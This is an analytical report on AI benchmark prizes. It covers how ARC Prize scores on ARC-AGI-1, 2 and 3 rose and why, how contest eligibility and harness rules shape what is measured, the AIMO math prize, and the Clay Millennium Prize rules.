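Practice with the format would have helped on both sets, so this comparison cannot rule it out. The foundation ran a relevant experiment while developing ARC-AGI-3. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. So a harness can greatly improve a model's performance on one game and not help on another, as one would expect if its strategies suited only some games, although two games are a small sample.

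### Progress that was coming anyway

Scores might have risen in 2024 without a prize. If so, systems from people with no interest in the money should also have improved, and scores on tests without prizes should have jumped too.

Until 2024, the general trend gave little reason to expect a jump. Developers had scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 since 2020, but the direct-prompting score had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Scores rose faster with models that reason before they answer. The preview of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024 scored 18% on the semi-private puzzles when asked directly. The prize had launched only three months earlier, too recently to have inspired the research behind o1. The rise from the contestants' 55.5% to o3's 87.5% therefore probably had little to do with the prize money, which OpenAI was not trying to win.

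The contest's publicity may still have led OpenAI to use more computing power than it would have on a little-known test. The run that scored 87.5% used 172 times as much computing power as the one that scored 75.7%, and would have cost about $456,000 for 100 puzzles at list prices.

Benchmark scores can also jump without a contest like ARC Prize. The best score on SWE-bench Pro, for example, more than tripled in eight months, although the benchmark's faulty tasks make the size of that rise uncertain.

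The prize's effect on the contestants' part of the 2024 jump is harder to determine. The leading technique was test-time training, in which a system copies its model for each puzzle and trains the copy on variations of the worked examples before answering. The MindsAI researchers Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were using it in 2023, a year before the large prize, and their system already held the record of 33%. They might have kept improving it without the 2024 contest. But the contest led many other teams to develop their own versions, and only teams that published their code could collect a prize, so the winning version became available to everyone.

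### Choosing a problem that looks ripe

Organisers may announce a prize when they sense that a problem is about to become solvable. The prize and the progress would then share a cause, and scores should already have been rising before the announcement. On ARC-AGI-1, the score had risen only 13 points in more than three years. The founders also said they launched the prize because they thought progress towards general intelligence had stalled and wanted to attract people with new ideas. However, Greenblatt's result suggests that the problem was closer to being solvable than they realised.

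This suspicion applies less to the later contests, because in 2024 the foundation committed to holding one every year until someone published a solution. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026.

But the design of the tests creates a related selection effect. The foundation looks for tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for current AI systems, so scores on a new version start near zero and can only rise. Some early failures will also reflect weaknesses specific to that year's models, which the next models may lack for unrelated reasons. Scores would rise less steeply after each launch if the designers had not looked at what current models could do.

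### Results held for a deadline

Kaggle contestants have some reason to hide their best system until the last days, so that rivals don't know what score to beat. Companies likewise save results for product launches. If this explains the jumps, scores should bunch around deadlines, and the recorded dates will be later than when systems first reached those scores.

Withholding does not explain the two most striking results of 2024 well. Greenblatt published within days of the start, though he had nothing to lose by waiting. OpenAI presented o3's scores on 20 December, almost six weeks after the contest had closed, on the last of twelve days of company announcements. That date suited OpenAI's schedule, and o3 may have reached the score some time earlier. But withholding can only delay a result by weeks or months, not raise a score from 33% to 87.5%. Kaggle records when each contestant's entry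 arrives, so one could check whether the best scores among the 17,789 entries from 2024 bunched at the end.

### How the scoring rule magnifies a gain

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 simply count solved puzzles. The rule for ARC-AGI-3 is more complicated, because the foundation wanted to reward systems that work out a game in few moves. In the form that the official scoring program uses, which *VISTA* (2026) sets out, the score for a completed level is

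S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the AI system needed. Squaring the ratio makes inefficiency expensive:

| Actions compared with the human figure | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 4% |
| 4 times | 6% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 1.25 times | 64% |
| Equal | 100% |

The foundation scores a level by squaring the ratio of human actions to the system's actions. A system that cuts its actions by about two-thirds, from 4 times the human number to 1.25 times, therefore raises its score about tenfold. The foundation chose the square because a plain ratio would give half marks to a system that took twice as many actions as a person, which it considered too generous. In official tests, it stops a system that exceeds five times the human number, so that system scores zero.

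*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, however, that the rule counts only moves in the game, so a system can improve its score by planning for longer before it acts. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum.

If GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had both completed every level and differed only in efficiency, Sol's score of 7.8% would mean it took 3.6 times as many actions as a human, and Astra's 62.7% would mean it took 1.26 times as many. Without the square, the scores would have been 28% and 79%. That rise is still large, but it is nearly threefold rather than eightfold.

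This probably overstates the effect of squaring, because most low scores seem to come from levels a system never finished. ARC Prize found that frontier models generally need about as many actions as a person once they understand a game, although it had expected AI systems to complete games but waste many moves. For such models, the way the rule combines levels matters more than squaring. In a five-level game, the fifth level counts five times as much as the first, and a player can reach it only by completing the other four. The last two levels carry 60% of the marks.

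To see what this does, suppose a system plays each level with human efficiency if it completes it, and has the same chance p of completing each level it reaches. Its expected score is

(p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵) / 15

When p, the success rate per level, is 42%, the score is about 8%, and when p is 88%, the score is about 63%. So roughly doubling the success rate per level would produce almost the whole rise from Sol to Astra. The model is a simplification, since later levels are harder and a system that solves the early ones is more likely to solve the rest. But it suggests that a steady improvement in the underlying skill could look like a sudden leap in the score, much as changing the question format made some abilities look emergent on MMLU.

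The rule also makes the percentages hard to interpret. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, because people who got stuck on a level got no points for it or for later levels. This problem doesn't affect the 2024 jump, because each puzzle was then marked either right or wrong.

### What became of the winners on the next version

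ARC Prize reads the jumps as signs of real advances. It called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough", and *ARC-AGI-3* claims that ARC was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint when reasoning models arrived. Sceptics suspect that the scores mostly show how well developers have learned the test. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July 2026, asks whether the ARC-AGI-3 results will turn out to be "a fleeting artifact" of models that lacked a good memory. The two readings predict different results on the next version of the test, where a winning system that had acquired a general ability should keep much of its score.

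*ARC-AGI-2* reports how the leading systems did on the semi-private sets of the first two versions in May 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| The ARChitects, winners in 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

This result seriously weakens the case that the first scores measured general reasoning. In December 2024 the foundation predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the new puzzles. The released model, which was not the version the foundation had tested, scored 3%. People also found the new puzzles harder, but the difference was much smaller. Two testers had scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private puzzles, and members of the public solved about two thirds of the second version's puzzles that they attempted.

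However, the table cannot show which systems had been tuned the most, because every system in it scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a range the foundation treats as noise. A heavily tuned contest entry would look the same as a general model with modest real ability. A version of the test with intermediate difficulty would have been more informative.

The methods did better than the individual systems. All of the top three entries in the 2025 contest used test-time training, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, and the winner built directly on the system that had just scored 2.5%. With the extra synthetic puzzles and other improvements, it reached 24% at about 20 cents per puzzle. Reasoning models' scores recovered further, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro reaching 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025. Software from the company Poetiq that made the model check and revise its answers raised its score to 54%,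 at 38 times the cost.

When the format changed again with ARC-AGI-3, the best reasoning model scored 0.5%, but within six months another scored 62.7%. The same two families of method kept proving useful, which supports the foundation's view that they were real advances. But existing systems scored close to zero on each new format, which supports the sceptics' view that a high score was little evidence of ability on tasks outside the format.

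The foundation has moved somewhat towards the sceptics' view. In 2024 it wrote that o3 had fixed a fundamental limitation of language models. By 2026 it believed that familiarity with ARC data was helping models on both grid-puzzle tests, and it argued that the models' reasoning still depended on what they had seen in training.

The next version of the test does not exist yet for Astra, but there is some evidence from how it played. In May 2026 the foundation found that leading models often noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule, or mistook the game for one they knew from training. In September it found that Astra wrote down compact rules for each game and used them to plan sequences of moves. This looks like progress on the weakness the test had exposed.

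Astra's results on unrelated tests are less impressive. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its broad index of AI ability, the same score as the model it replaced. On a harder edition of the index, released within days, Astra shared first place with a model from Anthropic. Because the index averages many kinds of work, including coding and factual knowledge, it could easily hide a real gain in learning new games. A set of unfamiliar games from a different designer would be a better check.

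### Farm shows and desert races

Economists have better evidence on whether prizes cause progress, but it comes from agricultural technology. From 1839 to 1939, the Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual shows at which inventors competed in trials for medals and cash, worth more than £1 million in today's money. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, matched these awards with patent records. Prizes brought in many more entries, especially when the society offered its gold medal, and the quality of patents from the same period also rose.

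The study addresses two problems that the ARC record leaves open. For part of the period, the society set its prize categories by strict rotation, so its organisers could not choose a field because it looked promising. This makes ripeness a much less likely explanation for the improvement. Brunt and colleagues also measured progress by patents, which the show's judges did not award, so learning to please the judges would not by itself have counted as progress.

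They conclude that the boost did not come only from inventors switching away from other work. This matters for the earlier example of a team with 100 working days, which depended on whether a prize redirects effort or attracts more of it. They also found that medals mattered more than money. If the same holds in AI, the publicity around ARC may have attracted more effort than the prize money, which would help explain why laboratories that could not collect the prize spent so much on the test.

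However, a contest can draw in many people and still miss the most valuable work. *Prestige and Profit*, another historical study, examined several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts in London offered between 1750 and 1850. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, and inventors whose work had commercial value usually patented it and ignored the prizes. ARC Prize has a similar problem. MindsAI had the highest score in 2024 but gave up the prize by declining to publish its code.

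Farm prizes also encouraged useful work more than ARC does. Farmers could buy a machine that won a trial, so its inventor had a reason to make it good at farming as well as at winning. ARC entrants lack this incentive because solving coloured grids has no practical use in itself.

The best-known modern example is the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the team with the fastest vehicle to complete a course of more than 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best one covered a little over 7 miles. In October 2005 the prize was $2 million, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, with Stanford University's the fastest. All but one of the 23 finalists got further than the best vehicle had in 2004.

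That last figure shows that almost the whole field had improved, so luck is a poor explanation. Tuning to the exact route is also unlikely, since the teams received it only shortly before the start. But the race does not isolate the effect of the prize, because the teams had a first attempt to learn from, the course was different, and sensors and computers were improving anyway. As with ARC-AGI-3, the format exaggerated the change, because a vehicle had to survive each mile to reach the next. The race is good evidence that an ability can improve very quickly after a prize appears, but weaker evidence that it would not have improved that quickly without the prize.

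### A comparison that would settle it

Finding out whether prizes cause progress in AI would require comparing similar tests with and without a prize. Comparing two sets of grid puzzles, only one of which had a prize, would not be enough. If the prize inspired a new general method, scores would rise on both sets, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the prize had no effect.

A better experiment would start with perhaps twenty abilities, chosen so that a method for one would be of little use for the others. For each ability, the organisers would write two tests with different formats, publish one and keep the other secret. They would then offer prizes for ten of the abilities, chosen at random so that they couldn't favour those already ripe for progress. General progress should raise the scores for all twenty, not just the ten with prizes.

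Suppose the average gains after two years were as follows:

| | Published test | Secret test |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities with a prize | 40 points | 25 points |
| Abilities without a prize | 20 points | 15 points |
| Difference | 20 points | 10 points |

The prize would then have added 20 points to the public scores, but only 10 of those points would have carried over to a test that nobody could prepare for. The other 10 would come from tuning, or from elicitation that works only in one format. The organisers could tell these apart by rerunning old models on the published tests with the winners' software, as Greenblatt in effect did with GPT-4o.

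Nobody appears to have run an experiment like this on AI benchmarks. Ten prizes on the scale of ARC's would cost about $10 million, and it would be hard to find twenty abilities that share no methods now that one general model can attempt them all. A cheaper version would rotate a single prize among several tests on a schedule fixed years in advance, as the Royal Agricultural Society did. Researchers could then see whether the secret scores for an ability rose faster in the years when it had the prize.

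## How eligibility rules decide what a contest measures

The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on the same benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 would be ineligible for the prize because it runs on computers outside the contest and its code is secret. Rules like these protect a contest against particular distortions, but they also determine which systems it measures. The winning score is that of the best eligible entry, and much better systems may exist outside the contest.

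### What each rule prevents

ARC uses five kinds of rule that are common in AI contests:

| Rule | Distortion it limits | Systems it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | Scores that nobody can reproduce or explain | Closed commercial models, and entries whose makers want to keep a method secret |
| No internet | Leaks of hidden tasks, and outside help during the test | Models available only as online services |
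| Compute or cost limit | Scores bought with brute force or a large budget | Very large models, and systems that reason at great length |
| Deadline | Endless retries, and comparisons between entries from different years | Methods that take longer to develop than the contest lasts |
| Organisers' discretion | Entries that obey the rules but defeat their purpose | Anything the organisers consider contrary to the spirit of the prize |

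ARC requires entrants to put their own code in the public domain and to borrow only code whose licence allows public sharing. Other people can then rerun a winning entry and see how it got its score. The rule exposes tuning but does not prevent it. For instance, the synthetic puzzles that helped Nvidia's team win in 2025 were allowed.

The ban on internet access protects the hidden puzzles. If an entry could send them to a company's computers, the company might keep them, or a person might solve them and send back the answers. According to ARC's rules, the ban excludes GPT and Claude models. Large companies can still enter, as Nvidia did with a system that ran on the contest's own machines.

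Each entry in *ARC Prize 2025* can use about $50 worth of computing power, twice the 2024 allowance, which is about 21 cents for each of the 240 semi-private and private puzzles. ARC needs a limit because a program with no insight could try every candidate rule if it had enough time. The limit does not cover money spent beforehand, so an entrant may start from a model that a large company has already paid to train.

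The 2025 contest ran from 26 March to 3 November. The organisers scored the entries on the private puzzles only once, after the deadline, so contestants had little chance to overfit to them. The Millennium Prizes for mathematics, by contrast, have no deadline.

ARC's organisers also reserve the right to give more or fewer awards than they advertised, so they can refuse, for example, an entry that exploits a flaw in the scoring. In 2025 they used this discretion to add five runner-up prizes for papers. But entrants cannot be sure in advance what will count. In March 2026 the organisers made a $425,000 first prize depend partly on an interview and the "solution type", a term they did not define on the prize page.

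### How the ARC rules changed

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 |
| Prize for reaching the threshold | $600,000 at 85% | $700,000 at 85% | $150,000 at 85% on ARC-AGI-2; $700,000 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| When winners must publish their code | Before collecting a prize | Before seeing their final score | Before seeing their final score |
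| Best score that won money | 53.5% | 24.0% | Due 4 December |

In 2024, MindsAI scored 55.5% but gave up the prize by keeping its code secret, so the ARChitects took first place with 53.5%. Chollet and colleagues still give MindsAI's score as the state of the art, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists MindsAI as the competition winner.

The rule made little difference to what the contest measured that year, because the two scores were only two points apart on a test of 100 puzzles, a gap that chance could easily produce. It mattered more for later entries. Nvidia's team built its 2025 entry on the ARChitects' published code, and other teams would have had less to build on if MindsAI had won the prize without publishing.

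Under the 2024 rules, a team could see its score before deciding whether to share its code for the prize. Since 2025, teams have had to share their code before seeing their final score on the private puzzles. The standings during the contest still show their scores on the semi-private set, but a team that keeps its code secret no longer gets an official private score to advertise. MindsAI competed under the new rule and won $5,000 for third place with a score of 12.6%.

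The organisers have since become stricter and will remove from the contest anyone who qualifies for a prize but does not publish, according to the current version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. This makes secrecy less attractive, but a result like MindsAI's would disappear from the standings, and the public would know less about what a secret system can do on the same budget.

The prize for reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 has become less important. Nobody claimed it in 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025), and the Nvidia team received $25,000 for the top score. The best paper earned $50,000, although the small model it described solved only 8% of the benchmark. Judges gave equal weight to a paper's accuracy, generality, theory, novelty, completeness and progress toward 85%, so a strong idea could make up for a low score.

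In March 2026 the organisers planned to give most of the ARC-AGI-2 prize money to the highest scores, because it would be the test's last year in an official contest. An early version of *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set aside $500,000 for those scores and $200,000 for reaching 85%. By June they had divided the same $700,000 differently. Eight progress prizes now total $275,000, another $275,000 goes to the best written account of a solution, and $150,000 goes to the first entry to reach 85%. Paying for a written account makes the score matter somewhat less, since a judge can mark down a method that works only on grid puzzles, but it also gives entrants a reason to write what they think the judges want to read.

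ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The foundation justifies this threshold by pointing out that people can solve all the games. But different people solved different games, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public ones. A faulty game or an unlucky run would also be enough to miss the threshold. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would have fallen short even if the model had been eligible.

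The ARC-AGI-3 contest also pays milestone prizes to the best entries that teams publish by 30 June and 30 September. These give teams a reason to share their results before the end. However, a team that wins $25,000 in June shows its rivals how its system works four months before the final deadline for the $40,000 first prize.

Entries for 2026 close on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December. As of early October, neither test has final results.

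### The gap on ARC-AGI-2

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle | Meets the contest's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia team's entry | November 2025 | 24.0% | $0.20 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 | No |
| Case and Danger's entry | 2026 | 31.5% | | Yes |
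| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | | No |

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program that contains no neural network and searches for a short rule that explains each puzzle's examples. On its own, AlexNot solved 13.3% of the public puzzles. It needs so little computing power that it can attempt all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which left enough time to also run the Nvidia team's 2025 system. Together, the two scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard.

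The new entry is probably a real improvement, since it contains the old winner, but the two scores are weak evidence of that. The 24.0% comes from the private puzzles, and the 31.5% comes from the standings, which use the semi-private puzzles and do not decide who wins. With 120 puzzles in each set, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 7.5-point difference could be chance.

Both entries trail Opus 5 by about 60 points, which is too much for chance to explain. The two hidden sets follow the same design, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain much of it either. But the gap has several causes, and for the 2025 winner they include eight months of general progress as well as the rules. Comparing systems from the same period is fairer. In late 2025 the best contest entry was 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which cost four times as much per puzzle, and 30 points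 behind the version with Poetiq's software, which cost about 150 times as much. By mid-2026 the entry from Case and Danger was almost 59 points behind Opus 5.

The comparison shows that AI systems can now solve most puzzles of this kind, and that contest scores of 24% and 31.5% are far below what is possible outside the rules. It does not show which rule matters most. To find out, researchers could give an open model a frontier laboratory's budget, or limit a closed model to 21 cents a puzzle. Familiarity with ARC's public puzzles may also help some models more than others.

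In their technical report, *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers attribute the remaining gap in accuracy mainly to engineering, but think that solving the puzzles cheaply still requires new scientific ideas. If they are right, the cost limit is now what makes the contest hard.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

The ARC Prize tests only open systems that are cheap to run, so the fact that it remains unclaimed is weak evidence about the limits of AI. Twice, a model has passed the 85% threshold without the prize being claimed. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues wrote that ARC-AGI "remains undefeated". That December, OpenAI's o3 passed the threshold, but it was closed and far too expensive to qualify. Opus 5 has since passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and that prize is also unclaimed. If open models fall further behind closed ones, an unclaimed prize will be even weaker evidence about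 AI in general.

The organisers can accept most of this, because they want the prize to produce something other people can use. Their rules state the main aim as progress towards "open" AGI, and offer prize money, free computing power and private scoring in return for publication. When o3 passed the threshold, ARC Prize said it would keep the contest going until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that could do the same. The cost limit also fits Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency.

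The objection is therefore a good reply to anyone who cites the unclaimed prize as proof that AI cannot reason, but not a good reason to abolish the prize. The objection is weaker because ARC also publishes scores on a Verified Leaderboard, where closed models can appear but cannot win money.

ARC Prize's testing policy for that leaderboard admits a company's online model only if the service earns more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that a company with many paying customers is under commercial pressure to make its model good at more than one benchmark. The rule should keep out systems built only for ARC, but a large company could still train a generally good model on ARC-style tasks. The rule also excludes closed models from small companies, though these companies can report their own results on a separate community leaderboard, which the foundation mostly does not check.

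The policy also limits each run to $10,000, yet the foundation lists GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% at a cost of $26,098, so readers cannot assume that the limit applied to every score on the leaderboard. The prize contest has less room for exceptions because its hardware sets the limit.

### The ARC-AGI-3 harness dispute

The ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard raised the harder eligibility question of which software counts as part of the model. At first the foundation tested every model through the same simple harness, with the same instructions and no tools. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of people who had written software for the test.

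The Duke University harness took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a known game but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one, which supports this policy. The 97.1% score also suggests that the model could read the screen and send commands well enough but lacked a strategy. Chollet argued that a generally intelligent system should not need such help, because ordinary people play the games without it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% in July 2026 showed that a simple harness can also cause problems. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once a game's record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

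OpenAI changed two settings for the model Sol. One kept Sol's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

The 7.8% came from the semi-private games, so the rise to 38.3% did not start there, although some comparisons implied that it did. Opus 5's 30.2% also came from the official test, so Sol's 38.3% does not show that Sol had overtaken it. The foundation considers the public games harder and expects models to do better on the semi-private ones, but Sol's official score was higher on the public games. Sol may have been familiar with those games, or the difference may be chance.

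ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises the possibility that the foundation tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the standard setup would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

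Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He acknowledged that different settings could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if companies clearly reported the settings and the cost.

By September the foundation was reporting results from two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses a company's own memory features, including stored reasoning that outsiders cannot read. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both:

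| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different effort levels. When both harnesses ran at the same level, the Provider Adapter harness added 45 percentage points at high effort and 36 at maximum. Effort hardly affected scores with that harness, which suggests that much of Astra's gain from extra effort under the standard harness came from making up for poor memory. Runs with more effort also cost less, because Astra needed fewer moves.

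The 99.9% score is more useful to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other models tested in the standard harness. Both scores depend partly on the harness, since even a simple one determines what the model will remember.

Evaluators can test Chollet's distinction by checking whether an aid still works on games its designers have never seen. The Duke harness failed this test on the one unfamiliar game the foundation reported. OpenAI's memory features passed it, because the 99.9% score came from semi-private games. This score is good evidence that the features were not tuned to particular games, but it does not show how much they would help outside this kind of puzzle.

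Other harnesses are harder to classify. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, which makes a model write a small program that predicts what each action will do. The model checks the program against all its earlier moves and then uses it to plan. The check prevents a common mistake, which is to revise the program to fit the current level in a way that contradicts earlier moves. In one game, a revised program made better predictions on the current level, but its agreement with past moves fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The final program, which had to pass the check, reproduced 99.6% of them, according to *Schema* (2026), a longer paper on the system.

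With Schema, Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, far more than with OpenAI's settings. A combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 99%. Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves. They also reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result, which gave them a second chance at a lucky score on those games.

Predicting what will happen and checking the prediction is a general method that people could use on many problems besides ARC. But Zeng and colleagues present Schema as a harness for ARC-AGI-3, so it would probably fail Chollet's rule. Results on the semi-private games would show whether it works on games its designers had not seen. Astra, a later model, needed less of this help, since it wrote down such rules without software prompting it to.

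The ban on harnesses built for the test also leaves a gap, because a company can still prepare the model itself for the test. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. There is no direct evidence that it did, and ARC Prize attributes the model's score to better reasoning. However, Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It did very well on a game with common mechanics, but scored below the older Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on that type of game would produce this pattern, though one designer's test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

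The prize contest, by contrast, allows entrants to build harnesses for the test. ARC Prize (2026) describes the first milestone winners, all of which run fairly small open models on the contest's hardware. Tufa Labs took first place with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes and runs Python code, much like the Duke harness. The second-place entry includes fixed rules for clicking on small, unusually coloured shapes that look like buttons. The leaderboard rules would not allow that kind of knowledge. A contest score therefore measures an open model together with the entrants' ideas about the games, while the leaderboard is meant to measure the model alone.

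Such help does not always improve a system. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its system worse, and the third-place entry got its best score with most of its extra components switched off. Its author also found that results on the public games predicted the leaderboard score poorly, as Duke's experiment would suggest.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) also pays only for open systems, but openness is part of its goal. According to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024), the trading firm XTX Markets created the $10 million fund to produce a publicly shared model that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. A closed model that won gold would not meet this goal, so the unclaimed money is less likely to mislead anyone about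 the limits of AI.

AIMO has held a series of smaller contests leading up to the main prize. The first, in 2024, used high-school problems of intermediate difficulty. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* reports that a team from Nvidia won the second and received $262,144. Nvidia also used data and techniques from its entry to train a model that it released. Organisers hope open contests will bring benefits like this, where work on the test also improves a product that other people can use.

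The third contest limited models to roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. On 1 December 2025 the leading entry had solved 38 of 50 problems, according to the forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). First place was worth about $270,000, but a team that solved 47 could win almost $1.6 million. Such a large reward for nine more problems gives teams a strong reason to tune their models, although the problems are hidden and nobody knows in advance how hard the last few will be.

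Closed systems have scored higher. After the 2026 IMO, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* also reports that four leading models all scored 42 out of 42 when Deedy Das, an investor, gave them the six problems. Das's test was informal, but Xiaohongshu says the IMO's organisers graded its answers. These results can't be compared directly with 38 out of 50, because the AIMO contest had different problems, tested earlier models and limited their size. Still, as with ARC-AGI-2, they show that a contest for open systems is a poor guide to the best that AI can do.

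In June 2026 AIMO started a contest with a stricter definition of openness. The makers of most "open" models let people download and run them but keep the training data private. The new contest allows only models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, according to AIMO Prize's *Big news! We launched a new competition* (2026). The makers of these models also publish their training data, so anyone can search it for the contest's problems. The rule makes contamination much easier to detect, but it also excludes nearly all the strongest downloadable models.

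The marking is stricter too. Earlier AIMO contests checked only a final number, which a system can sometimes reach by guessing or by faulty reasoning. In the new one, experts grade complete proofs for six IMO-style problems. A lucky answer therefore helps much less, but with so few problems, one that happens to suit a model can change its score by a sixth of the total marks.

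## Prizes paid for an achievement instead of a test score

A benchmark uses a sample of tasks to infer an ability, whereas some prizes pay for the result the sponsor wants. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, offers $1 million for a solution to each of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions it chose in 2000. A correct proof is valuable even if its author never proves anything else.

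Most distortions that affect benchmarks don't affect a prize like this. No training data contains the answer to an unsolved problem. Submitting hundreds of attempts does no harm, because an attempt that succeeds by luck is still a proof. A team that tuned its system to one problem for years would deserve the money as much as any other winner.

Goodhart's law still applies to the wording of the goal and the choice of who accepts the result. Someone may meet the sponsor's description without supplying what the sponsor had in mind, and contestants can aim at satisfying whoever judges the result. Both difficulties arose in the autumn of 2026, when researchers using AI announced solutions to two of the seven problems.

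### The Clay Institute's rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which date from September 2018, allow an award only if four conditions hold:

1. A "Qualifying Outlet", normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians around the world generally accept the solution.
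4. It answers the questions in the problem's official description.

To judge acceptance, the institute may consider what independent researchers have published about the solution, how often conferences discuss it, and whether it has won other awards. If the institute decides the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the field. The institute accepts no direct submissions and does not tell people why it rejected their solutions.

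Other mathematicians have two years to find a mistake, and many will want to look, so a contestant can't win by persuading one referee. But the institute has sole authority to interpret the rules and normally keeps its records secret for 50 years, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the rules consistently.

The rules also cover flaws in a problem's wording. For five of the seven problems, a counterexample might disprove the official statement but leave the real question open after rewording. The institute may then pay a small award from other funds and keep the $1 million for the reworded problem. For the other two, P versus NP (a question about the limits of efficient computation) and the Navier–Stokes problem, the institute accepts a solution in either direction.

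### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by its constant density) and ν its viscosity, or internal friction. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side adds up what causes it: friction, differences in pressure, and an outside force f, such as stirring. The second equation says that the fluid keeps its volume. The prize question is whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call the second possibility a blowup or singularity.

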